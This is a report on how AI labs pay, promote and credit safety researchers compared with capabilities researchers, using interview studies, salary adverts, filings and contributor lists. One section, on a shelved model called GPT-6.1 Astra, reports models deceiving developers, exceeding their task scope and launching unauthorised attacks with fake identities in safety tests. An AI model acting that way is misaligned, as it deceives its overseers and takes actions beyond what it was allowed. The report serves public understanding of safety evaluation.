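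Fear of bad press can also limit the recognition that responsible AI staff receive. One company kept quiet about its responsible AI work in case journalists found fault with it. Staff there would have found it hard to build a reputation outside the company, however good their work was.

Ten interviewees said that responsible AI came second to a useful product and financial success. Staff therefore learned to describe their work in commercial terms. When a team wanted more data, one told them that users would share more if the system's explanations were better. Kate, in the study by Ali and colleagues, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Describing the work this way probably strengthens a promotion case too, but it works only for problems with a commercial side, so it is of little use to someone who discovers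 a harm that costs the company nothing.

One interviewee's team made delays less contentious by using "time-boxes", in which a product team agreed to postpone a launch by a fixed number of weeks and work on its responsible AI problems in the meantime. Ruth's request for two more weeks of testing would be much less risky for her at a company where this was normal. But Wang and colleagues note that such agreements are hard to enforce, and a team can put in the effort without solving the problem.

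### Do these findings apply to frontier labs?

Most of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed concern older predictive systems, such as those that score job applicants or loans, and they say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to large generative models. They call for studies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in particular, because the speed and high stakes of these companies' work may create different problems. The people Wang and colleagues interviewed worked in fields such as finance, entertainment, healthcare and electronics, though one interviewee's industry is withheld.

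No interview or survey study of how frontier labs promote their staff has turned up since the review's cut-off in August 2025. Two newer studies suggest that the older pattern has continued with generative AI, though neither is specifically about frontier labs. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) draws on interviews with 35 developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Twenty-two said that reducing risks raised engineering costs, and this work was hard to prioritise unless the developers could connect it to business success. *Organization Matters* (2025) is about red teaming, in which people attack a generative model to find its flaws. Students, recent graduates and women often did this work, and they had little authority or recognition in their organisations.

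The closest match is *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which includes interviews with researchers at frontier companies. The interviews were about AI that speeds up its own development, not careers. All the frontier researchers said this was regularly discussed inside their companies, and one was impressed that "the leaders are aware of these worries and talk openly about them". In 2019, by contrast, Rakova and colleagues found that responsible AI could be a "taboo topic". But open discussion is weak evidence about rewards. The ethics staff in the study by Ali and colleagues also met with plenty of goodwill, but still didn't get much time before a launch.

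Some of the older findings probably apply to labs. Labs have launch dates and closely watched benchmark scores, and a safety researcher who wants a delay faces the same conflict with colleagues as an ethics specialist would. Other findings depend on conditions that are less common at labs. Labs have full-time safety teams, so fewer people should have to do the work as volunteers. Rakova and colleagues excluded people who only did research, but many safety staff at labs are researchers who can show their published papers to a promotion panel or another employer. A lab with several safety teams also gives people somewhere to go if they fall out with a manager.

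Safety may also have more prestige than the fairness work that many of these studies cover. An entertainment company employee interviewed by Wang and colleagues said that some coworkers cared deeply about AI safety and could be persuaded to care about fairness if somebody presented it as part of safety, but not if it sounded like legal compliance. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that results for responsible AI staff could make safety researchers' position look worse than it is.

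The samples are also small and may be biased. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could bias the results in either direction, since people with a grievance may be keener to talk, while those with the most to lose may stay silent. In Rakova and colleagues' study, 11 of the 26 interviewees (42%) were volunteers. Even with a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between 26% and 61%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the researchers found some interviewees through recommendations from earlier ones. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), on how people who build AI safety tests expect others to use them, is based on only five interviews.

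These studies rarely have a comparison group, which is a bigger weakness for the question of promotion. Product teams also found reorganisations stressful, according to Ali and colleagues, and an engineer who maintains old software might have much the same complaints about performance reviews as an ethics specialist. To know whether responsible AI staff do worse, researchers would have to ask them and other staff the same questions. They could also ask people who have done both jobs. Seven of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had moved into official responsible AI roles from other roles in the same organisation, most often from project management, but the study doesn't compare their chances of promotion before and after the move.

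A lab could make a better comparison by using its own records to count how many years safety and capabilities staff hired at the same level took to reach the next one. People who switched between safety and capabilities work would be especially informative, because their ability stays roughly the same while the job changes. The lab would also have to check how their careers were going before the switch, since some people change teams because they have already stopped advancing.

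## Are safety researchers paid less than capabilities researchers?

Job adverts are the best public evidence about ordinary salaries at AI labs. California makes employers with 15 or more staff publish the salary range they expect to pay, and Anthropic has advertised safety and capabilities research jobs there at about the same time. No matching pair of adverts from OpenAI or Google DeepMind has turned up, so the comparison is almost entirely about Anthropic.

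### Advertised salaries at Anthropic

In January 2026, Anthropic advertised a salary of $315,000 to $340,000 a year for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a safety research job in San Francisco. It advertised more, $340,000 to $425,000, for *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, a capabilities job working on the first stage of training a language model.

Other adverts, which survive as copies on job boards, mostly show no pay gap. Two older Anthropic adverts, *Research Scientist, Interpretability* and *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling*, had the same salary range. In 2026 Anthropic again listed interpretability at the same range as a capabilities job, *Research Engineer, Pretraining*. But the newer version of its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advert had a much lower maximum than *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* on the same job board.

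| Date of adverts | Safety job | Capabilities job |
|---|---|---|
| Older, undated | Interpretability: $315,000–$560,000 | Pretraining Scaling: $315,000–$560,000 |
| January 2026 | Alignment Science: $315,000–$340,000 | Pre-training: $340,000–$425,000 |
| 2026 | Interpretability: $350,000–$850,000 | Pretraining: $350,000–$850,000 |
| 2026 | Alignment Science: $350,000–$500,000 | Pretraining Scaling: $350,000–$850,000 |

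Both times, Interpretability matched the capabilities jobs, while Alignment Science had a lower maximum. Safety work therefore doesn't seem to be paid less in general. An undated Anthropic advert for an engineer to train reward models also had a range of $350,000 to $500,000. That work serves capabilities as well as safety, yet its maximum was no higher than Alignment Science's in 2026.

Salary ranges are also a poor way to compare what equally senior people earn. According to a 2024 version of Anthropic's job posting for *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, pay within the range depended partly on a recruit's place on the company's internal performance ladders. A wide range probably means that the company would hire at several levels, with the top figure for the most senior hires.

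The advertised pay range for Alignment Science has changed a lot. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* listed $280,000 to $600,000 in 2024, compared with the narrow range of January 2026. One job board's copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), dated June 30, gave a single figure of $350,000. The market value of alignment researchers is unlikely to have changed that much in two years. Anthropic was more likely hiring at different levels at different times. If so, the lower maximum means that the team had fewer openings for very senior people, which would be a different kind of disadvantage.

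The two January jobs also had different requirements. The pre-training advert listed a master's degree or doctorate among its qualifications, while the Alignment Science advert required only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. The difference in seniority is even greater with Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Universes*, a job building realistic environments in which models learn to carry out long tasks. Its pay range was $500,000 to $850,000, but it called for good research judgment or senior technical experience, so comparing it with the January alignment job would exaggerate the pay gap.

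All four 2026 jobs in the table started at $350,000, so researchers at the lowest level may well have earned the same base salary on any of these teams. They were also paid well compared with ordinary engineers. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported a range of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers at Anthropic in August 2026.

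The figures for OpenAI cover jobs that are too different to compare directly. In December 2025 the company advertised for a head of preparedness, who runs its framework for tracking severe risks, at $555,000 plus equity. Its robotics jobs in September 2026, which included both lab technicians and machine learning engineers, had base salaries of $177,000 to $500,000, according to LADbible's *OpenAI London employees get an average of £2.3m per person each year* (2026). The head of a programme would normally earn more than an engineer, so these numbers don't show whether OpenAI pays safety staff well for their level.

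### Why equity can outweigh salary

Advertised ranges cover only base salary. They leave out the recruit's starting level, any signing award, and any increase the company makes to beat a rival's offer. They also leave out equity, which can be worth more than the salary.

OpenAI's British subsidiary, for example, had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £87.3 million on wages and salaries and £168 million on share awards, according to its accounts, as reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). That is about £794,000 in salary and £1.5 million in shares per person. With other benefits, the total was roughly £2.3 million, about two thirds of it equity. The share figure is an accounting cost, so staff could not necessarily have sold their shares for that amount.

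LADbible, citing the Guardian, also reported a wide gap between the lowest and highest earners included in the average, with the largest packages going to researchers who help build OpenAI's models. This suggests that capabilities work pays best there. But the subsidiary also has sales and marketing staff, and the reported figures don't separate out safety researchers, who may earn much more than the lowest-paid staff.

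In January 2026 Anthropic advertised an alignment research job in London at £250,000 to £270,000, about a third of the average salary at OpenAI's subsidiary. The two figures aren't comparable, because the average covers everyone already working at a different company after a year of fierce bidding for staff, and the advert was for a new recruit.

Equity can widen or shrink a pay gap. In an invented example, a lab hires Ruth at a salary of $350,000, with shares worth $400,000 a year, and hires her colleague one level higher, at $425,000 with $600,000 in shares. The salary gap is 21%, but the gap in total pay is 37%, and it grows to 44% if the share price triples. If both had received $400,000 in shares, the gap after the tripling would be only 5%. To know whether safety staff earn less overall, an outsider would need to know the levels at which labs hire them and the size of their grants,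 and the adverts give neither.

When a researcher joined can affect their wealth more than their salary or whether they work on safety or capabilities. In August 2025, Anthropic was close to a deal valuing it at $170 billion (Shibu, 2025, *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*). By May 2026 its valuation was $965 billion, according to LADbible. That is a more than fivefold increase, though a share price rises less than the valuation when a company issues new shares. A safety researcher who joined before the 2025 deal could easily be richer than a better-paid capabilities researcher who joined a year later.

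Equity also gives safety staff a financial stake in the company's growth, and so in the success of capabilities work. A safety researcher's shares rise when a new model sells well, regardless of what she has found about its safety. If she holds $1.2 million in shares and her warning causes a delay that lowers the share price by 5%, she loses $60,000. Her colleagues and managers lose money too, which could make them less willing to listen to her.

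Anthropic seems to be aware of this conflict. A job applicant told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that an interviewer had asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock became worthless. Anthropic's job adverts mention a scheme that matches donations of equity, but even staff who plan to give their shares away have a reason to care about the price.

Anthropic appears to pay safety and capabilities researchers roughly equal base salaries in ordinary research jobs, though the maximum is lower on one important safety team. The evidence for this is fairly weak because it comes from a handful of job adverts and leaves out most of what researchers earn. There isn't enough evidence to say whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind pays safety researchers less than equally senior capabilities researchers.

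### Does executive pay depend on safety?

Anthropic published more detail about executive pay when it filed to go public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

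The filing also states that all seven co-founders receive equal compensation (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). Each held between 231 million and 244 million shares, worth about $21 billion to $30 billion at the valuations under discussion before the listing. Chris Olah, the interpretability researcher, is one of the seven, and his stake is almost the same as those of co-founders with titles such as chief compute officer. At least one safety researcher has therefore done as well as his capabilities colleagues. But he holds that stake because he is a founder, and the equal-pay rule doesn't cover employees.

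Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, each received a salary of $654,167 in 2025. Anthropic raised both salaries to $1.4 million in July 2026. In February 2026, it also gave each of them about 1.4 million stock options and 2.4 million restricted stock units, which become shares if the holder meets certain conditions. It gave each of them another 537,000 units in July. Gerut valued each person's 2026 awards at about $505 million if Anthropic reached a valuation of $2 trillion.

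Once Anthropic goes public, the units pay out in quarterly instalments over several years, as long as the Amodeis stay at the company. *Exclusive-Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters story on KSL about an earlier version of the filing, describes the same two conditions. Neither report mentions any payment that depends on safety results. Journalists would probably have noticed a safety bonus at a company that emphasizes safety so heavily, so the Amodeis are unlikely to have one.

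Companies can attach unusual conditions to executive pay. SpaceX made one of Elon Musk's share awards depend partly on founding a human colony on Mars. Anthropic has instead tried to protect its mission by having a trust elect a majority of its directors. The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The directors it elects could decide to reward executives for safety. Under the arrangements reported so far, though, the Amodeis get richer when a product launch raises the share price, and preventing an accident makes them richer only if it affects that price.

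### Offers of $100 million

In June 2025, reports emerged that Meta was offering staff at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic $100 million signing bonuses to join a new "superintelligence" lab, set up to catch up with its rivals. At least seven people left OpenAI to join, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025). Some reported packages were worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years.

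The lab's purpose was to build more capable models, so these were mainly offers for capabilities work. No safety researcher is publicly known to have received a comparable offer, but such offers are private, and Meta may have approached some safety researchers without anyone reporting it.

Secrecy is one likely reason. A researcher who can cut 10% from a $2 billion training budget saves the lab $200 million, so a $100 million bonus is a good investment. Labs keep many such methods secret, so a rival that wants the expertise has to hire someone who has it. But labs publish much of their safety research, and rivals can read it for free, so that work may give a researcher less bargaining power than a secret training method would.

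Anthropic refused to match these offers. Dario Amodei said that the company assigns every candidate a level and doesn't negotiate over it, because it wants to treat people fairly and systematically. He argued that someone shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, happened to pick their name. Shibu reported that Amodei sent all staff a message to the same effect. In August 2026, Axios described Anthropic's approach to job offers as "What you're offered is what you get," so the policy seems to have lasted.

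Fixed levels probably protect safety staff, although Amodei didn't present them as a way to do that. When a company matches outside offers, the biggest raises go to the people its rivals most want. In 2025 those people mostly built models, so matching would have opened a pay gap between them and safety researchers at the same level. Fixed levels prevent this, but they don't guarantee equal pay, because a company can still put one group on higher levels or give it a higher pay range.

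The risk is that capabilities researchers leave. Amodei said that Meta had recruited far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, and that many had stayed because they believed in the mission. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Burleigh's figures offer some support. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. But most of that period came before Meta's offers, and the figures don't distinguish between teams.

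Some safety researchers may have become just as rich through equity. After SpaceX went public, roughly 400 current and former employees held stakes worth more than $100 million, according to Fore. An early safety researcher at Anthropic could be in a similar position. But this wealth comes from joining the right company early, so a safety researcher looking for a job today can't count on it.

Capabilities researchers therefore have a clear advantage in exceptional offers. Very few people will ever receive one, but the possibility makes a capabilities career more valuable on average. A one in 1,000 chance of a $100 million bonus has an expected value of $100,000, nearly twice the annual difference between the midpoints of Anthropic's Alignment Science and Pre-training salaries in January 2026.

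## How high can a safety career rise inside a lab?

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that senior researchers care not only about money but also about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. A safety researcher's chances of getting these depend on what her lab promotes people for and how much authority its top safety jobs carry.

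### What labs promote people for

No frontier lab appears to have published the criteria it uses to promote researchers. Anthropic assigns every recruit a level but hasn't published what each level requires. Google and Meta have company-wide review systems that grade staff largely on their impact, though neither has publicly explained how its AI lab applies them to safety research. No information about promotion at xAI has turned up.

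The most detailed account of OpenAI comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on its coding agent, Codex. He published *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025, soon after leaving. After just over a year there, he was in the top 30% by length of service because the company had grown from 1,000 to 3,000 people (Willison, 2025). French-Owen called OpenAI extremely meritocratic, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI*. He thought leaders rose mainly by having good ideas and carrying them out, and that being bad at presentations or office politics held people back less than it would elsewhere.

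This helps a brilliant researcher who hates meetings, but some ideas are easier to carry out than others. French-Owen's team took Codex from its first lines of code to launch in seven weeks, and everyone in the company could see the result. Ruth's best idea may be to test a model for two more weeks, which she can't do unless somebody senior agrees to wait.

French-Owen also thought OpenAI did more safety work than outsiders might guess. Many people were building safety systems, mostly against practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Fewer worked on theoretical risks, such as AI systems that seek power. Most of this work was unpublished, and he thought the company should publish more of it. If he is right, many safety staff at OpenAI can't build a reputation through papers and depend on colleagues for recognition, as do researchers whose training methods are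 secret. But he worked on a product team, and his account predates the company's 2026 reorganisation of its safety teams.

### The most senior safety jobs

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader (Stan 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving. She reports to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. According to the newsletter post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. If Chen reports to Sam Altman, the chief executive, the head of safety systems is three levels below him.

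The change gave a safety leader a bigger job, since Glaese was already OpenAI's head of alignment, as Gizmodo points out. The newsletter's title also makes it sound like a demotion for safety. The job title was not entirely new, because Lilian Weng, who ran safety systems before Heidecke, was vice-president of research and safety for a few months in 2024.

Public information about other labs is older and more limited. The table gives the date of each announcement or report, and some of the earlier entries may be out of date.

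| Lab | Post and holder | Date | Reports to | Also runs capabilities work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety | July 2026 | Mark Chen, chief research officer | Yes, judging by the title |
| OpenAI | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | September 2026 | Mia Glaese | Apparently not |
| Anthropic | Jared Kaplan, responsible scaling officer and chief science officer | October 2024 | Unclear | Yes |
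| Anthropic | Jan Leike, a leader of alignment research | May 2024 | Jared Kaplan | Apparently not |
| Google DeepMind | Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment | 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Summer Yue, director of alignment | February 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | No current holder identified | – | – | – |

Google DeepMind also has a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab, leads the council, so safety has a sponsor at the top. But leading a council is different from managing a department, and it's unclear how much Legg can help an ordinary safety researcher get promoted.

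Kaplan, as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, has the most formal authority of anyone in the table. The company's responsible scaling policy sets out which safeguards models need as they become more dangerous. Under the October 2024 version, the responsible scaling officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model met the requirements for release. But Kaplan is a co-founder, best known for research showing that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. He did not rise to the job through safety work, and neither did his predecessor, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was then chief technology officer.

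Heidecke is a better example of a safety career. He joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and was head of safety systems by 2024. Jain, who replaced him, had also led safety teams. So someone can start in safety and rise to run a department without first becoming known for capabilities work. Judging by these few posts, anyone who wants to go higher at OpenAI or Anthropic currently has to be responsible for capabilities as well. That wasn't always so. When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he described himself as its head of alignment and an executive, in posts quoted by Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*.

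A good argument for combining the two responsibilities is that many safety problems arise in training, and a leader who controls training can fix them there without relying on another department. Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which leaves less time for a separate team to check a finished model. The danger is that the multitask problem recurs at Glaese's level. If Altman judges her mainly by how quickly models improve, she has a reason to assign her best people to that work and promote those who help with it. If he also judges her by safety, the merger could improve safety researchers' prospects. How OpenAI assesses her is not public.

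A grand title may also come with less authority. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and its seven employees moved to other teams. Achiam resigned in July.

It can even be hard to tell whether a safety team still exists. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and spread the work across other teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded it, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Frequent changes to senior safety posts are themselves a problem for a researcher who hopes to lead such a team.

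### Moves into and out of safety

Several people who held these posts later moved to other kinds of work. The best known is Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who led OpenAI's preparedness team. In July 2024 the company moved him to research on training models to reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI said he would still contribute to safety. A former senior employee found the move alarming because Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

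The move suggests OpenAI's leaders thought Madry was more useful on reasoning than on preparedness. It also suggests they rated him highly, since reasoning was about to become one of the company's most important projects. His career probably didn't suffer, but the safety team lost an influential leader.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over preparedness and left it in 2025. He worked as an intern on a healthcare team, then became OpenAI's head of recruiting. He didn't move into capabilities research, and an executive seeking higher rank wouldn't have volunteered to be an intern, though people sometimes list him with Madry as a safety leader who moved away.

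Lilian Weng took a more roundabout route. She worked on robotics and applied research at OpenAI before she turned to safety, left in late 2024, and co-founded a rival, Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2026 she stepped down, saying her health could not sustain the stress and workload. A day later OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. Having run a safety department evidently didn't stop OpenAI from hiring her for capabilities work. Her earlier research may have helped, so someone who had only worked on safety might find the same move harder.

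Other senior people have moved toward safety or stayed in it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had led the later stages of training its models, left for Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, but stayed only about six months. Leike, who already worked on alignment at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 to lead alignment research there.

These moves are weak evidence about prestige, partly because most senior jobs at a lab are not in safety. Suppose a lab has 100 senior posts, 10 in safety and 90 in capabilities, and that each year 10% of the holders leave their posts and pick a new one at random. One safety leader leaves, with a 90% chance of moving to capabilities, and nine capabilities leaders leave, each with a 10% chance of moving to safety. The expected number of moves is 0.9 in each direction, but a safety leader has a 9% chance of switching fields each year and a capabilities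 leader has a 1% chance, even though nobody prefers either field. At almost any lab, a list of safety leaders who switched will therefore seem to show that safety has little prestige.

We would learn more from knowing who asked for each move and whether the replacement was as senior. A lab that fills its top safety post with a junior person, or leaves it empty for months, probably values the post less than one that sends its best manager. Jain's interim title in July left this question open. By late September, press reports were calling her the head of safety systems, without "interim".

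### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. It expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

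Jain explained that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and more often went beyond what it was supposed to do to finish a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The news also followed OpenAI's recent decisions to pause development of models over similar concerns.

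This is the clearest public case of safety tests stopping a major launch, and it suggests that safety staff at OpenAI have some influence. The company gave up a flagship release at a bad time over behaviour much like what Ruth found, whereas the ethics specialists in the interview studies rarely got even a few weeks' delay. The decision seems to have been based on a company standard that the model failed. Such a standard protects the person who ran the test, much as a required ethics review does.

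The case is weaker evidence about what happens to safety staff who find a problem that doesn't hurt the product. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or opens applications without permission, so commercial and safety concerns largely overlapped here. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after a series of incidents in which its agents had targeted outside organisations. Outsiders can't tell from Jain's public explanation whether she could have stopped the launch by herself or whether she advised somebody else who did.

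The standard has not caught every problem. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive developers. It often seemed to realise it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

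Capabilities staff lost less than the word "scrapped" implies. OpenAI kept the base model, the product of the first and most expensive stage of training, for use in later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It also described testing a model's alignment before its own staff use it widely and again before the public does. If that becomes routine, people who design the tests will have a say in every model, which would give them steadier authority than winning one argument.

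### How insiders see the two groups

Staff at OpenAI have long seen themselves as belonging to separate camps. Altman called them "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff, according to a 2023 article in The Atlantic. The often-quoted remark shows that the divisions were obvious by then, but not which tribe had the higher standing.

Leike was more direct when he resigned in 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He already had a senior title and a famous team, so his complaint was about influence and resources.

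But capabilities researchers can be refused resources too. In early 2026, people close to Jerry Tworek, a leading researcher on OpenAI's reasoning models, said the company's leaders had rejected his requests for more staff and computing power, leading to a stand-off with the chief scientist. The article reporting this, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, also covers the departure of Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave. Two people familiar with her exit said the company had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. Both accounts are consistent with OpenAI putting ChatGPT first and leaving safety work and long-term capabilities research to compete for the remaining resources.

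David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic that October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His essay appeared five days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision is consistent with his criticism, since a company can stop a model that clearly fails its tests and still give the people who write the tests too little time.

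The number of safety leaders who have left OpenAI is weaker evidence of their standing than these accounts are. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of safety and ethics among the summer's departures, but also the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy. One source described the departures as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Some people also leave for things a promotion couldn't give them. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, wanted more independence and freedom to publish. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he still called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work.

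The harshest accounts come from xAI. In February 2026, as two co-founders and several engineers were leaving, a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" there. Another former employee said that Elon Musk, who runs the company, saw safety as a form of censorship. Both were unnamed, and two people can't speak for a whole company. If they are right, though, a safety researcher at xAI would have trouble earning the esteem of Musk, whose opinion matters most there.

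At Anthropic, by contrast, worrying about AI seems to be part of fitting in. When Kevin Roose of the New York Times spent time at the company in 2023, he met engineers as well as safety researchers who were preoccupied with the dangers of what they were building. Leike, Schulman and Vallone all joined after leaving OpenAI, which suggests that experienced people expect the company to take safety work seriously. Amodei has reportedly worried that new recruits are coming for the money instead of the mission. If they are, the early staff's respect for safety work could become less common as the company grows.

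Respect for safety work at Anthropic doesn't remove the pressure to compete, either. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards there, resigned in February 2026, partly to write poetry, as Axios (2026) reported without naming him. In his farewell letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for the organisation to let its values govern its actions. He didn't complain that colleagues looked down on his work.

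## Who gets credit when a frontier model is released?

Colleagues at a lab can see who solved a hard problem, but other employers rely mostly on what is public. Labs keep many training methods secret, so a researcher may not be free to describe her best work in a job interview. Her name on a famous model's contributor list at least shows that she worked on the model.

Researchers use these lists as credentials. A conference profile from the AI Accelerator Institute introduces Andre Saraiva of OpenAI as "one of the key contributors" behind the o1 and o3 models. He is one of 47 core contributors OpenAI lists for o1. LLMPeople, an unsigned online directory, counts the model reports that name each researcher. It notes that Juntang Zhuang, who leads pretraining at xAI, highlights his work on GPT-4o on his homepage. Both men work on capabilities, and two examples can't show how much employers care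 about such credits.

Outsiders can also use the contributor lists to follow a safety researcher's career. Johannes Heidecke was a co-lead for model safety on GPT-4 in 2023 and the safety lead for GPT-4o a year later. Saachi Jain, who replaced him as head of safety systems in 2026, had led audio safety for GPT-4o and was one of eight safety leads for o1. OpenAI's managers knew their work and didn't need a list to promote them, but a recruiter at another lab could have found both of them in the lists years earlier.

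### OpenAI's detailed lists

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists contributors under six main headings, such as pretraining, vision and deployment, with dozens of subheadings for particular tasks. The names under each are in alphabetical order. Safety has no main heading. "Model safety", with 26 names, comes under "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment", and other safety tasks come under evaluation or deployment. The five subheadings that contain the word "safety" list 49 different people.

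Some of these credits are very specific. Sarah Shoker is the only person listed under red teaming for non-proliferation, humanitarian law and national security, so an employer can tell exactly what she did. OpenAI also credited 29 people in pretraining or vision with "training run babysitting", watching over the long computation that produces a model and dealing with faults. Success in this work is as hard to see as in much safety work, so OpenAI evidently can give public credit for preventing problems.

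The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives safety its own main heading, "Preparedness, Safety, Policy", and lists 45 people under it. Four of them are leads, one each for safety, audio safety, preparedness and red teaming. Safety staff made up a slightly smaller share of all leads than they did for GPT-4 (4 of 71, compared with 7 of 76). The change probably means little, because GPT-4o handled sound and images as well as text, and OpenAI named separate leads for many technical parts.

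Safety is most prominent in the credits for o1, a reasoning model from 2024. OpenAI divided that list into two sections, "Reasoning Research" and "Reasoning Technical Safety". About 180 people appear under research and 70 under safety, with 17 in both, so roughly 30% of everyone on the list has a safety credit. The safety section lists eight leads, and the research section lists seven people under "Leadership".

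The research half of the o1 credits also has a grade that safety lacks. OpenAI named 21 people as "foundational contributors", and none of them appears under safety. This may be reasonable, since nobody can test a new kind of model until somebody has made it work. But an employer looking for the people who mattered most to o1 will probably start with those 21 names.

### Lists by rank, time or function

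Google's first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), groups people mainly by rank. It lists 34 leads for the model, one of them for safety, and 44 for the Gemini app, three of whom had safety in their job descriptions. Together, that is 4 of 78 leads, or about 5%. The report then lists many "core contributors", who had a significant impact throughout the project, and "contributors", who were partially involved. Google ordered the names within each rank randomly and described their contributions as equal.

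In the Gemini report's contributor list, only the leads have a topic beside their names. Toby Shevlane, for example, is listed only as a core contributor. He was first author on a 2023 paper about testing models for extreme risks, which the report cites, so a reader who knows that paper can guess what he did for Gemini.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides people into core contributors and contributors by how much of the project's duration they worked on it. It lists each group alphabetically by first name and has no heading for safety. Hakan Inan, the first author of a paper on Llama Guard, Meta's filter for unsafe prompts and answers, is listed as an ordinary contributor with no stated role. A rule based on time is hard to dispute, but it could work against safety staff who join a project late. Someone who tests a nearly finished model intensively for a month will rank below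 someone who worked on it at a normal pace for a year.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, groups contributors by function under three headings, "Research & Engineering", "Data Annotation" and "Business & Compliance", and lists names alphabetically by first name. Safety again has no heading, so anyone who worked on it must be listed under one of these. The report also names about 30 data annotators, the people who label or write examples for training. *Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2025), a comparison of language models, calls this a rarity in technical papers.

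### Newer lists say less about roles

Google's more recent lists contain less information. *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors without roles. The order is partly a joke, since the initials of the opening first names spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash". Gheorghe Comanici comes first because his first name starts with G, so his position doesn't show that he did most of the work, as it would in many fields.

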